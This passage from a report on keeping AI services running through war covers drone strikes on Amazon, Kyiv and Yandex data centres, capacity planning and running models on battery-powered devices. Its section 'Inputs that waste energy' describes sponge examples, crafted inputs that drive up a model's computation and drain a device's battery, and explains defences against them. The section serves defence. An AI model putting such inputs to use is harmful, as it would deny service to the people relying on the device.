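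Amazon's repair estimates grew longer as it learned more. It first expected to restore connections within several hours, but by the next morning it expected to need at least a day. On 3 March, Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon now expected a "prolonged" recovery. In September, Amazon gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only at two of the sites, so customers who had waited for the repair lost that data.

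Within a day, Amazon had advised customers to restore their backups in another region, "ideally in Europe". In its September statement, which the Council on Foreign Relations quotes, Amazon said most had been able to restart elsewhere, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach. This is Amazon's own account, and "most" could conceal many failures. But it is consistent with the pattern of damage, since the drones could reach a copy in the next zone but not one in Europe.

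### Kyiv: similar strikes, different results

Russia struck data centres and network buildings in Kyiv repeatedly in September 2026. The attack of 23 September disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households (Antoniuk, 2026, *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers*). Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026) describes the strikes of the following days. The companies supplied most of the details in the table.

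| Company | What the strike did | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| Datagroup | Damaged a data centre in an office building | None: services ran from backup sites |
| Kyivstar | Damaged an engineering office and a building with network equipment | None |
| Utels | Damaged a data centre with its core network equipment and cut the power | Most back within about two hours |
| Pautina | Hit several sites, damaging equipment and lines | Nearly half the network lost service for a time |
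| Crazy Network | Hit a central internet exchange | Outages in Kyiv, Vinnytsia and the Khmelnytskyi region |
| Cosmonova | Hit a data centre, which had to shut down | Several television channels went off the air |

Datagroup and Cosmonova are the clearest comparison. Drones hit two office buildings one day apart, one housing a Datagroup data centre and the other a Cosmonova data centre. Datagroup had other sites ready to take over, and its customers apparently noticed nothing. The broadcasters Cosmonova served went off the air. Part of the difference could be luck, since details of the damage are not available, but backup sites are the only explanation in either company's account.

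A weaker arrangement, like the one at Utels, can still be good enough. Two hours is far too slow for automatic failover, so engineers probably restored power or moved connections by hand. That delay is acceptable for a shop or a school, but not for an air-raid warning service. After the attack, Ukraine's foreign minister said that people need internet access to receive warnings of incoming drones and missiles.

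Crazy Network's outage affected customers more than 200 km from the building the drones hit. An AI company with servers in both Kyiv and Vinnytsia could have lost access to both if its traffic went through that exchange. Operators should therefore check the network routes between their sites and their users as carefully as they choose the sites.

### Yandex: three data centres in four days

Yandex runs Russia's main search engine, a taxi and delivery service, a bank, a cloud platform and an AI assistant called Alice. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones hit three of the company's six data centres between 8 and 11 October 2026. Kyiv called the strikes a response to Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centres.

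*Сбой в сервисах «Яндекса»* (Bevza, 2026), an article in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, reports that a fire stopped the site at Sasovo on the night of 8 October, taking down one zone of Yandex's cloud platform. The next day, a strike knocked out several modules of the site at Kaluga. On 11 October, the site at Vladimir stopped completely, and the cloud lost a second zone. Yandex called what remained unstable, put the platform into an emergency mode and then a restricted one, and stopped giving customers additional resources.

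The three sites are roughly 200 to 370 km apart, much further than Amazon's zones. That distance would protect well against a fire or a local blackout, but it gave little protection against drones that could reach all three. Leonid Konik, who heads the Russian technology publisher ComNews, told Bevza that as far as he knew Yandex fully backed up one data centre with another. He said that because three were hit in four days, the strikes might also have damaged the backup copies. If Yandex had spread its load across six equal sites with just enough spare capacity to lose any one, losing three would have left it able to serve 3/5 of its normal load.

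#### What came back, and in what order

The main consumer services returned first. By the evening of 11 October, about half a day after the news from Vladimir, Yandex said people could again use Alice, search, maps, taxis and email, though some functions were missing. AI Studio, the platform for companies that build Yandex's models into their own software, was still only partly working on 12 October.

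Most of the rest came back by 14 October. Karymova (2026), in *Yandex Cloud*, gives Yandex's list of business services for that day, and Kommersant's *«Яндекс»: большинство устройств с Алисой AI снова доступны* (2026) covers the consumer devices.

| Function | 11–12 October | 14 October |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, on the web and in the app | Available again, with gaps | Partly restored: text, images, files and a mode for hard problems |
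| Smart speakers and televisions | Faults | Alarms, timers, weather and answers back; calls off, baby monitor unreliable |
| Smart-home control | Faults | Fully back, but other makers' devices unreliable |
| Model interfaces for businesses | Partly working | Back for text, images, live conversation and document search |
| Speech | | Synthesis fully back; recognition back in its main versions |
| Asynchronous web search | | Midnight to 6 a.m. only |
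| Batch inference, automated workflows, dedicated models | | Off |
| New cloud resources | Suspended | Quotas possible |

*Batch inference* means sending many requests at once for the provider to process when it has time. A *dedicated model* runs on servers reserved for one customer, which may be idle when that customer is not busy. Asynchronous search also lets customers collect results later, so Yandex could run it at night, when fewer people were using the same machines. AGN Moskva's *Восстановлена работа ряда корпоративных ИИ-сервисов Yandex Cloud* reports that an older interface for transcribing recordings was still off when the other services returned.

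The order suggests that requests from people waiting for an answer came before work that could be done later. It may also partly reflect which systems were easiest to repair. Prime's *«Яндекс» восстановил все сервисы для пользователей и бизнеса* (2026) reports Yandex's announcement on 29 October that every service was back with its "key functions". That wording doesn't show whether batch inference was one of them. The announcement came 18 days after the last strike. On 12 October, some of Bevza's experts had predicted that the core services might stabilise in two to three weeks.

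Alarms and timers should not have been on the list of repairs, because they need only a clock, and a speaker can have one built in.

#### What users saw

Users' accounts are less positive than the company's. A passenger in Moscow told Meduza in *Alice is still chugging along* (2026) that on the day Yandex announced the return of its taxi service, she watched the app search for a car for half an hour. A driver had in fact accepted the job and phoned her, but the app had switched the payment to cash, which she did not have, and the driver could only take a transfer to Yandex's bank, which was also down. The next day, Yandex's maps showed her no bus times, or wrong ones, while they worked properly for a friend.

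Another reader wrote that Alice was still running but showed "clear signs of a personality breakdown". If the reader was serious, Yandex may have been running Alice on a weaker model or without the user's history, and users would have needed to know that. Meduza chose the most interesting of several hundred letters, so the published ones are examples of what could go wrong and can't be used to estimate how often it did.

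Company statements can also change within hours. On 11 October, the state news site Vesti reported at 15:52 that Yandex's services were working normally, and at 17:25 that some functions were still unavailable. A hospital or bank that depends on a cloud service should test it directly before trusting an all-clear.

The damage spread far beyond Yandex's own products. Meduza lists problems at St Petersburg's airport, several news sites, a fast-food chain's app, and services that people with diabetes use to monitor their blood glucose. People also could not order taxis or food in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, which were not at war.

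#### What Yandex could not recover

By 10 November, Yandex had restored access to 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data and had given up on recovering the other 2.84 percent, according to Prime's *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ более чем к 97% данных в Yandex Cloud* (2026). Yandex blamed the loss on severe equipment damage and on customers not having backups on the platform. Customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. Yandex now turns on backup by default for every new virtual machine (a rented share of a server), which customers previously had to do themselves.

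The default probably matters more than it seems to, because most people never change default settings. The 2.84 percent loss is harder to interpret, because it could mean old test files spread across thousands of customers or the entire records of a few small companies.

Data on Disk, Yandex's public file storage service, took longer to return, but almost all of it came back. Users could reach 99.55 percent of it by 19 November, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 99,5% данных на «Диске»* (2026), and 99.99 percent of their files by 2 December, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление* (2026). Yandex had told users in November that a file they could not open was not necessarily lost, which gave them a reason to wait before recreating it.

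The company trains AI models on its three supercomputers, which are in data centres that the drones hit. ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026) reports that the supercomputers were undamaged. The Council on Foreign Relations expected the strikes to set back Russian AI because the machines use American chips that Russia cannot easily replace.

### Where to put the spare site

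Losing two sites at once is now a realistic planning case, and Bevza concludes that Russian companies have to design for it. A determined attacker can hit more than two. To serve everyone after losing m of n equal sites, a company needs n / (n − m) times the hardware that its load requires. Surviving two losses therefore takes three times the hardware with three sites, 1.5 times with six and 1.25 times with ten. This spare hardware costs less with many medium-sized sites than with a few huge ones, although each extra site needs its own staff, network links and grid connection.

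Replacing lost capacity after an attack is slow. Experts Bevza interviewed estimated that rebuilding comparable data centres would take about a year and a half, and one of them expected new GPUs to take up to two years and ordinary servers three to four months. Even undamaged servers have to stay off until engineers have checked the power, cooling, fire protection and network. Konik doubted that other Russian companies had enough free capacity. Yandex also designs its own servers, so its software may not run on other companies' machines without changes. The digital ministry helped Yandex find extra sites, according to a headline on the Govorit Moskva page *«Яндекс» сообщил о восстановлении большинства корпоративных AI-сервисов*.

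Yandex also arranged for three other cloud companies, Selectel, K2Cloud and VK Cloud, to take in its stranded customers quickly. A second provider protects well against one company's mistakes, but it may be just as exposed to the war. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) reports that drones had also hit a VK data centre by 23 October.

A site abroad can be out of the attacker's range or behind a border that the attacker does not want to cross. Ukraine's parliament changed the law days before the invasion of February 2022 to let government bodies move data to foreign clouds, and Amazon helped move more than 10 petabytes. PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, moved its systems abroad in under 45 days. The main obstacles today are cost, law and cables.

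Storing copies is much cheaper than keeping processors ready. At typical cloud prices, a petabyte of storage costs about $20,000 a month, while 1,000 GPUs at $2 an hour cost about $1.5 million a month, whether or not anyone uses them. A sensible compromise is to keep all the data and weights abroad, reserve enough processors there for the most urgent work, and rent more when needed. However, there may be too few to rent if other companies in the region need them at the same time.

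Laws often limit which data can leave a country. Russia requires companies to keep Russians' personal data in databases inside the country, and Yandex is adding cloud sites in other Russian regions. The UAE generally bars the transfer of health data abroad, with some exceptions, so a clinic there may not have been allowed to follow Amazon's advice to restart in Europe. These laws seldom cover a model's weights, but a patient's question to the model is health data. Governments can agree on exceptions in advance. Estonia, for example, keeps copies of important state databases in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, which has legal protections like those of an ordinary embassy. A company needs similar written permission before a war, because a ministry under attack is unlikely to answer quickly.

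A foreign site is also useless to people who cannot reach it. Ukraine can use cables across its land borders with several friendly countries, but the Gulf states rely heavily on seabed cables, which Iran has publicly threatened. Satellites help only as long as their ground stations work. Late on 23 September, a fire damaged a switchboard and a generator at a Starlink station in central Poland that helps connect Ukraine. Antoniuk reports that the Polish authorities were investigating possible sabotage but had not said who was responsible.

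A country that might be cut off would need a small site at home as well as one abroad. The foreign site protects the data and serves users who still have a link, while the home site handles the services people cannot do without.

### Who gets the remaining processors

Suppose a company has three sites with 300 GPUs each. Its normal load needs 600 GPUs, so it can lose one site without users noticing, but it loses two. The load figures in the table are invented but plausible.

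| Type of work | GPUs normally | GPUs after the loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and safety | 30 | 30 | None; same model on reserved processors |
| Other people waiting for an answer | 370 | 185 | A smaller model that needs half the computing |
| Batch work | 200 | 0 | Paused, then run at night on spare processors |
| Total | 600 | 215 | |

The company can still answer everyone with a third of its processors, with 85 processors left over for breakdowns and the rush of people retrying. The saving comes from using a model with fewer active weights. Producing one token takes about two arithmetic operations for each weight the model uses, so using half as many weights takes about half the computing.

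Work that protects lives should stay on the model its users have tested. A hospital that has checked one model's summaries for dangerous mistakes doesn't have that evidence for another model. This work is usually a small part of the load, so keeping it on the same model takes little extra capacity. In the example, moving it to the smaller model as well would free only 15 GPUs.

Within each group, the operator can rank tasks by the harm they prevent per hour of processor time. A minute on one GPU can transcribe many emergency calls or produce a few seconds of video, so video generation should be among the first functions shut off. Shortening answers and limiting requests per user also reduce the load. If demand still exceeds capacity, it is better to refuse some requests immediately and tell those users when to try again than to accept every request and let most time out.

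Deciding what counts as life and safety is harder. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists 55 national critical functions, which is far too many to put first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* uses the narrower idea of "life-safety critical functions" and names water, healthcare and emergency services among the fields whose staff should help with the planning. In wartime, the armed forces will also claim a share of the remaining capacity, and the size of that share is much easier to settle beforehand.

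Cloud companies often do not know what their customers' software is for. A glucose-monitoring service and a fast-food app may both have looked to Yandex like a few rented servers. Customers therefore have to declare their urgent uses in advance, and the provider has to check them, or everyone will claim to be urgent. Telephone networks in the United States already let authorised officials and emergency workers enter a code that gives their calls priority when the lines are full. An AI provider could similarly issue priority access keys, each with a limit on how much computing can be used with it.

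### Working without AI

If the remaining processors cannot cover even the urgent work, people have to do it. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect this to become harder as AI gradually displaces human labour in electricity, transport and communications. They also point out that AI helps to run the power grid it depends on. After a blackout, a grid company that relies on AI in a distant data centre could need the model to restore power but be unable to reach it until the power is back.

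Ukrainian crews restored power by hand after the blackouts of 2015 and 2016, but such skills fade without practice. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found a growth fell from 28.4 percent before its introduction to 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall, but such a drop after only a few months of use is worrying.

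*Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (Price, 2026) proposes training programmes that would keep a reserve of people able to do essential jobs without AI. Price compares the problem with COBOL, an old programming language that few people now learn. When the pandemic put 24 million Americans out of work in 2020, states had to call COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep their unemployment systems running. A reserve like this suits an outage of weeks, but it would be too slow for the first hours, when only the people already on shift are available.

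An ambulance control room can work out how many extra call handlers it would need if its AI failed. Suppose the AI cuts the time a handler spends on each call from six minutes to four. Ten handlers can then take 150 calls an hour with the AI and 100 without it. If the AI failed on a night with 130 calls an hour, the queue would grow by 30 callers every hour. To prevent this, the service needs three extra handlers it can call in, or a rule for shortening the less serious calls. It also needs paper forms, a printed list of phone numbers, and a shift every month or so in which handlers work with the AI switched off.

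## Running models locally with little power and little or no link

If an AI system in a control room fails, call handlers can use paper forms instead. But a drone has no crew on board to take over, and a medic treating several casualties is too busy to do the AI's work by hand. Without a link, the only AI available to them is a model running on the device itself or on a nearby computer. That hardware has limited memory and often runs on a battery, so the operator first has to decide what the model needs to do.

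### Choosing the tasks, then the model

A good way to sort tasks is by how soon their loss causes harm. If an ambulance service loses its link, transcription of emergency calls has to resume within seconds, while summarising the month's calls for managers can wait weeks.

Killcommons, in *Edge-Enabled Multimodal Clinical Workflows Under DIL Operational Constraints*, sorts the tasks of US military medicine by level of care. Killcommons heads ZuluCare, which is developing an offline computer for medics. The first level, combat first aid, is designed to work without a link and keeps only triage advice, casualty records and, where equipment allows, imaging of injuries. Forward surgical teams, which have an intermittent link, also get AI help with reading scans. Long-term patient records are available only at the fourth level, in hospitals with a dependable connection. Killcommons reports that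 all these functions kept working in trials, but the slides include no measurements, and the formal evaluation was still unfinished.

The next step is to find the smallest model that does the chosen tasks well enough, which may not be the one with the best general scores. *Benchmarking Local Language Models for Social Robots using Edge Devices* (Lamouille, Zorec and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models of 0.27 to 8 billion weights for use in a teaching robot. On multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25 percent, a version of Qwen3 with 1.7 billion weights came first with 57 percent. The four models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored 45 to 55 percent. Gemma3 with 1 billion weights did no better than guessing, yet an AI judge gave its explanations the highest teaching score. Five human raters ranked a sample of four models in the same order as the judge. One model scored zero on the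 multiple-choice questions because it got the answer format wrong, so some of the other scores may also partly reflect how well a model follows formatting instructions.

General benchmarks can produce a shortlist, but the operator then needs to test the candidates on real examples of the task, starting with the smallest model. This takes more examples than people tend to expect. If a model makes no dangerous mistakes in n test cases, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its true rate of such mistakes is about 3/n, or about 3 percent for 100 cases.

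*Open-weight* models, which anyone can download, suit offline use because they do not depend on the provider's servers. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM2.5* presents models of about 1 billion weights for phones, vehicles and small connected devices, and *Faster Reasoning at the Edge* describes one of them that reasons step by step before it answers. *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Google released Gemma 4 12B for laptops in June. Two other companies have fitted much larger models onto personal devices. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* describes one for phones, and Edge0 (2026) offers one for phones and one for laptops.

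| Device | Model | Weights | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone or vehicle computer | LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking | 1.2 billion | under 0.9 GB |
| Phone | Edge0-35B | 35 billion | about 2.5 GB |
| Phone with 12 GB | Bonsai 27B, smallest version | 27 billion | 3.9 GB, plus working memory |
| Laptop | Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | laptop needs at least 16 GB |
| Powerful laptop | Edge0-145B | 145 billion | 29 GB at peak |

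Edge0-145B fits on a laptop because it consists of many small sub-networks, called *experts*, and uses only about 10 billion weights for each token. Software fetches the experts the model needs from slower memory. Edge0 claims that the model rivals leading cloud models at some coding and reasoning tasks. These are Edge0's own figures, and the 29 GB peak in memory use is hard to reconcile with the 40 GB library of experts that Edge0 describes in the laptop's main memory.

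Whichever model the operator picks, someone should disconnect the device from the internet, restart it and check that the software still opens, because some programs verify an account or licence online every time they start.

### Device, nearby server, split or cloud

A model on the device needs no link, so jamming cannot stop it. A server in the same building or vehicle can hold a larger model and serve a whole team. According to Chen and colleagues, such a server needs little coordination and keeps data on site, but long prompts and many users at once can quickly fill its memory. The server is also a single target for an attacker, and its users need a working connection to it. Where people stay in one place, a cable is the best connection because nobody can jam it from a distance.

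Splitting one model between a device and a server is riskier than running it all on the device, even when nobody is jamming the link. Sun, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-DP*, drove robots around a laboratory and a campus garden and measured their wireless connection. It averaged 93 megabits a second indoors and 73 outdoors, where it sometimes fell almost to zero behind obstacles. In existing split systems, sending data took about half the total time, and the robot wasted energy while it waited.

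Intra-DP reduces the waiting by sending some results while the robot is still computing others. It was up to twice as fast as earlier split systems and used up to 75 percent less energy. It also prepares a plan for each link speed, including zero, and switches plans as the speed changes. The plan for zero works only if the device holds the whole model, which was possible here because the test models were fairly small image-recognition networks. Splitting such a model is a good way to save energy while the link lasts. With a language model too large for the device, the user still gets no answer when the link breaks.

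A device can also use a cloud model while the link works and keep a smaller local model in reserve. The two can work together. In the method *ConfigSpec* (2026) examines, a small model on the device drafts several tokens, and a large model in the cloud checks them and corrects any it would have written differently. The device's energy use per accepted token rose steeply with the size of the drafting model, which favours a very small one. If the link fails, the small model could continue alone, but its mistakes would reach the user uncorrected, so the screen should clearly show when this is happening.

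| Arrangement | What still works without the cloud | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Device only | Everything it could do before | Smallest model, limited by the battery |
| Nearby server | Everything, for users who can reach the server | One target, which needs its own power |
| Split model | Nothing, unless the device holds the whole model | Depends on a fast, steady link |
| Cloud with local reserve | The tasks the small model can do | Sudden fall in quality |

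Small Wars Journal's *The Power Trap* (2026), a commentary on US forces in the Pacific, argues that the mismatch between power and satellite links is most acute for systems that alternate between onboard and remote computing, and that these systems can cause sudden spikes in demand at forward command posts. A partial answer is to always run essential tasks locally and use the cloud only for extras, so that losing the link adds no load to the device. Where a fixed site has reliable power, it can make sense to use the cloud as the fallback, as with a roadside unit that switches to it when its own computer fails.

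### Three ways to reduce the computing

*Quantisation* stores each weight in fewer bits. In a simple 4-bit version, software divides the weights into small groups and finds the largest in each group, ignoring signs. It divides that number by 7 to get a step size, then rounds every weight to the nearest whole number of steps. Suppose a group contains the weights 0.31, −0.70, 0.12 and 0.04. The step is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1, so the software stores 3, −7, 1 and 0. When the model runs, these become 0.3, −0.7, 0.1 and 0. Real groups are larger. A common format has 64 weights in each group and 32 extra bits to describe the group's scale, or 4 + 32/64 = 4.5 bits per weight. A model with 7 billion weights then takes up 3.9 GB instead of 14 GB.

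PrismML compressed Qwen3.6 27B, an open-weight model, much further. The result, Bonsai, has one version that allows each weight only three values and another that allows only two. The scores below are PrismML's own.

| Version | Size | Average of 15 tests | Mathematics | Tool use | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 54 GB | 85.0 | 95.3 | 80.0 | 72.6 |
| Three values per weight | 5.9 GB | 80.5 | 93.4 | 74.0 | 65.2 |
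| Two values per weight | 3.9 GB | 76.1 | 91.7 | 66.0 | 59.6 |

Results vary widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. The smallest version is still very good at mathematics, but it lost 14 points in tool use (operating other software, such as a map or a database). An assistant that has to look up drug doses offline would need tool use more than mathematics. A phone also needs more memory to run the model than the file size suggests. The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model* gives the larger version's memory use as 7.2 to 8.5 GB, while an iPhone with 12 GB of memory makes only about 6 GB available to one app.

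*Distillation* trains a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. The teacher first assigns a probability to each possible answer for many examples. The student then learns to reproduce those probabilities, usually along with the correct answers. The probabilities give the student more information than the answers alone. For example, if the teacher rates a call 60 percent urgent and 40 percent routine, the student learns that the case is borderline.

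In 2020, Xin and colleagues compared Google's text-classifying model BERT with DistilBERT, a version distilled from it that has 40 percent fewer weights. DistilBERT took 40 percent less time to run. It lost 1.4 points of accuracy at telling whether film reviews were positive, but 9.4 points at telling whether one sentence follows from another. Distillation can therefore reduce accuracy much more on a harder task than on an easy one.

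*Early exit* keeps all of a model's layers but skips the later ones when an earlier one gives a confident enough answer. Designers add a small classifier after each layer to produce these answers and measure their confidence. Xin and colleagues also tested this on BERT. On film reviews, it cut running time by 40 percent with a loss of 0.6 percentage points of accuracy, and by 47 percent with a loss of 2.1 points. Early exit is harder to use in a chatbot, because later tokens need cached results from every layer, including the skipped ones. Sun and colleagues also warn that combining it with a split model makes errors unpredictable and requires expert tuning.

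A related method runs a light model first and a heavy one only in cases of doubt. Anoosha, Thakker and colleagues (2026), in *EcoFair*, tested it on photographs of skin lesions in a simulated system. The light model gives each possible diagnosis a probability p, and the software calculates the entropy

H = −Σ p log₂ p

which is high when the model is unsure. With two diagnoses at 98 and 2 percent, H is 0.14. At 50 percent each, it is 1. The heavy model takes over if the entropy is high, if harmless and dangerous diagnoses are nearly equally likely, or if the patient's age and the lesion's position suggest a higher risk. This cut the energy for analysing images by up to 68 percent compared with always using the heavy model. However, the effect on finding cancers in the worst-served group of patients was mixed, with improvements in some tests and not in others.

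The saving depends on how often the heavy model has to run. If the light model uses energy E₁ per image, the heavy one uses E₂, and a share q of images needs both, the average is

E = E₁ + q × E₂

Suppose the light model uses 1 joule per image (E₁) and the heavy model uses 10 (E₂). If a fifth of the images need the heavy model (q = 0.2), the average is 3 joules per image, 70 percent less than using the heavy model alone. If all of them need it (q = 1), the average is 11 joules, 1 more than using the heavy model alone. Smoke, darkness or a dirty lens could raise q on a field device when power is short, so a plan for a long outage should assume a high q.

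### Speed and energy on small boards

Two studies measured language models on *single-board computers*, which are complete computers about the size of a bank card. *Cloud to Edge* (Renney, Trad and colleagues, 2026) compared boards with and without special AI chips. *Seeing at the Edge* (Liao, Kondle and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the same boards with a different version of the software. All the models in the table have about 1.5 billion weights in the part that writes text. The energy figures cover the whole board.

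| Hardware | Tokens a second, Renney and colleagues | Joules per token, Renney and colleagues | Tokens a second, Liao and colleagues | Joules per token, Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5Stack module with AI chip | 2.6 | 0.57 | | |
| Raspberry Pi 5, main processor | 0.3 | 35 | 8.1 | 1.16 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo AI chip | 6.3 | 0.88 | 22.3 | 0.43 |
| Jetson Orin Nano, main processor | 6.9 | 1.83 | 16.1 (with an image) | 0.91 |
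| Jetson Orin Nano, GPU | 9.1 | 1.17 | 24.9 (with an image) | 0.59 |

The two results for the bare Raspberry Pi 5 can't both be typical. Lamouille and colleagues measured 6.6 tokens a second for a slightly larger model on the same type of board, so something probably slowed the Pi that Renney and colleagues used. Their main finding, that AI chips improve energy efficiency by up to 40 times, depends on that slow Pi. In Liao and colleagues' test, the Hailo chip made the Pi 2.7 times as efficient, which is a safer figure for planning.

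The M5Stack module needed about 1.4 watts, the Pi with the Hailo chip about 6, and the Jetson 12 to 13. Renney and colleagues put a data-centre GPU at 300 to 380 watts or more. Such a GPU cannot run on 5 watts, though it may use less energy per token because it can answer many people at once.

Short tests can overstate how fast a board runs under continuous work. Without the Hailo chip, the Pi overheated after 14 to 17 minutes of continuous work and lost about 24 percent of its speed, even with a fan and a room temperature of 20°C. It would probably slow down sooner in a closed vehicle in summer. With the Hailo chip, it stayed about 30°C cooler and kept its speed for the full half hour.

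Pictures cost less energy than long answers. For one medium-sized picture and an answer of N tokens, Liao and colleagues' measurements fit two straight lines:

- Pi with Hailo chip: 10.3 + 0.386 × N joules
- Jetson's GPU: 2.8 + 0.563 × N joules

The Jetson uses less energy than the Pi for outputs shorter than about 42 tokens, such as naming what is in a picture, and more for longer ones, such as a paragraph. But the Jetson draws 5.7 watts when idle, compared with about 4 for the Pi. The extra 1.7 watts add up to about 6,100 joules an hour, so the Jetson would need to handle more than 800 very short requests an hour to save that much.

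### How long a battery lasts

Running time is the battery's energy divided by the power drawn. The table assumes a 100 watt-hour (Wh) battery, about the capacity of a large laptop's. It would weigh 0.4 to 1.1 kilograms at the 90 to 260 Wh per kilogram that Renney and colleagues quote for drone batteries.

| Load | Power | Time on 100 Wh |
|---|---|---|
| Small board | 5 W | 20 hours |
| Larger board | 25 W | 4 hours |
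| Laptop running Edge0-145B | about 120 W | 50 minutes |
| Data-centre GPU | 380 W | 16 minutes |

These times leave out motors, radios and screens. Small Wars Journal reports that in recent Pacific exercises, drones that used to loiter for hours ran down rapidly once jamming forced them to process data on board. It gives no figures, but the effect can be roughly estimated. Suppose a small quadcopter needs 150 watts to hover. A 100 Wh battery would keep it in the air for 40 minutes, or 34 if it also powered a 25-watt computer. With the same battery and computer, a light fixed-wing drone that cruises on 30 watts would fall from 3 hours 20 minutes to 1 hour 49 minutes. The computer shortens running time most in machines that otherwise use little power, including sensors that sit on the ground for weeks.

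Running a model locally can also save energy. A small satellite internet terminal typically draws 25 to 40 watts, several times as much as a Raspberry Pi running its own model. Someone with one battery and one terminal would do better to ask the local model questions and switch the terminal on only for a few minutes at set times.

A Pi that idles at 4 watts lasts 25 hours on 100 Wh if nobody asks it anything, and about 24 hours if it answers a question every minute, so asking fewer questions saves little energy. Switching the board off between uses saves more, as long as nobody needs an answer during the minute or so it takes to start.

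### Inputs that waste energy

An attacker who can send text or pictures to a model may be able to drain the device's battery without breaking into the device. In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues introduced *sponge examples*, inputs crafted to make a model do as much computation as possible. These inputs raised the tested models' energy use by a factor of 10 to 200. Such inputs may cause very long answers or break up into unusually many tokens. Others keep the model's confidence low, so it never exits early and every case goes to the heavy model. In the same year, Hong and colleagues showed that small changes to images could remove 90 to 100 percent of the benefit of early exit.

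The harm depends on the hardware. A Pi with a Hailo chip draws between 4 and 5 watts when idle and under 7 when busy, so an attacker could shorten its battery life by only about a third. The more serious effect on the Pi is a queue that delays real requests. A laptop that goes from 10 watts to 120, or a sensor that normally sleeps, could drain its battery in a fraction of the planned time.

Detecting such inputs is difficult. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers on the security of models that run on devices. About a third of the attack papers dealt with inputs crafted to mislead a model, but none of the defence papers covered them. A hard limit on the work per request is more dependable than detection because it applies even if nobody recognises the attack.

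Ordinary software outside the model should enforce the limit, since a crafted input can influence the model. This software can cap input length, answer length in tokens, running time and the number of cases per hour sent to a heavy model. The operator should also give each sender a separate allowance and reserve some of the battery for urgent tasks. The operator can then calculate the worst case. On the Pi with the Hailo chip, processing a picture and generating a 256-token answer takes 10.3 + 0.386 × 256 = 109 joules, so 100 Wh (360,000 joules) is enough for about 3,300 requests. With a cap of 64 tokens, each request uses at most 35 joules, and the same battery energy is enough for more than 10,000.

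Capping output length reduces quality if it cuts answers short. When Liao and colleagues lowered the cap from 256 to 64 tokens, the share of correct answers on the Pi fell from 60 to 48 percent. The difference was only three questions out of 25, but a drop is plausible because a typical answer was about 120 tokens long, well over the lower cap. Asking the model for brief answers should help, and an operator can test this in an afternoon.

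### What to send, store or carry by hand

Sending S bytes over a link of R bits a second takes 8 × S / R seconds. The table gives this time for a slow radio at 9.6 kilobits a second and a faster link at 1 megabit a second.

| Item | Size | At 9.6 kbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text report | 1 kB | 0.8 seconds | 8 milliseconds | Send at once |
| Cropped photograph | 100 kB | 83 seconds | 0.8 seconds | Send if someone needs it to decide |
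| Day's log, one report a minute | 1.4 MB | 20 minutes | 12 seconds | Store, then merge |
| One minute of video at 4 Mbit/s | 30 MB | 7 hours | 4 minutes | Keep on the device; send a description |
| Small file of changes to a model | 50 MB | 12 hours | 7 minutes | Wait for the better link |
| New model | 10 GB | 96 days | 22 hours | Carry on a drive |

Real links are slower, because encryption, addressing and repeated messages use part of the capacity. It is sensible to count on half the rated speed. At half speed, a unit that transmits at a rated 9.6 kilobits a second for ten minutes twice a day could send about 360 kB each time, enough for three cropped photographs and 60 reports. Someone should decide in advance what to send first, because the link may drop partway through.

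A local model makes a slow link far more useful by turning 30 MB of video into a 1 kB report, but headquarters cannot tell whether the report is right. The unit should take another minute or two to send a still picture when a decision has serious consequences, such as whether a building is empty. The device should also keep the original video until someone has had a chance to check it.

Some data should not go over the link even when there is enough bandwidth to send it. Patients' names and a unit's exact position are valuable to anyone who intercepts them, and a long transmission helps an enemy find the transmitter.

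Changes to a model can be much smaller than the model. *PrismML fits 27B model on iPhone* mentions that the software company Cognition trained a trillion-weight coding model at four data centres on three continents, exchanging compressed updates in one to two minutes per round. Sending only what has changed also helps in the field, though the times would be quite different because data centres have very fast links.

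### Merging records after a break

While the link is down, the device has to store new records and rank them for sending when the link returns. Killcommons describes a local queue that sends urgent items first, transfers only the parts of a record that have changed and resolves conflicts by a fixed rule. Conflicts are the hardest part. For example, two medics may treat the same soldier while their tablets are offline. One records a dose of morphine, and the other later updates the blood pressure reading. If the software keeps only the newer version of the record, the morphine entry is lost and a surgeon may give a second dose.

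The software should store each dose, reading or observation as a separate entry that no one can overwrite. It can then merge records from two devices by combining their lists, without losing any entries. Some facts, such as a blood group, can have only one value. If two devices hold different values for one of these, the software should show both to a person.

Counters are a safer way than clocks to tell which change came first, because jamming or spoofing of satellite signals can make clocks wrong. Each device counts its own changes to a record and keeps the latest count it has seen from every other device. If tablet A holds the counts (3, 2), for three changes made on A and two on B, and tablet B holds (2, 2), A has everything that B has, so B can copy A's version. If A holds (3, 2) and B holds (2, 3), each has a change that the other lacks, and the software has to merge them.

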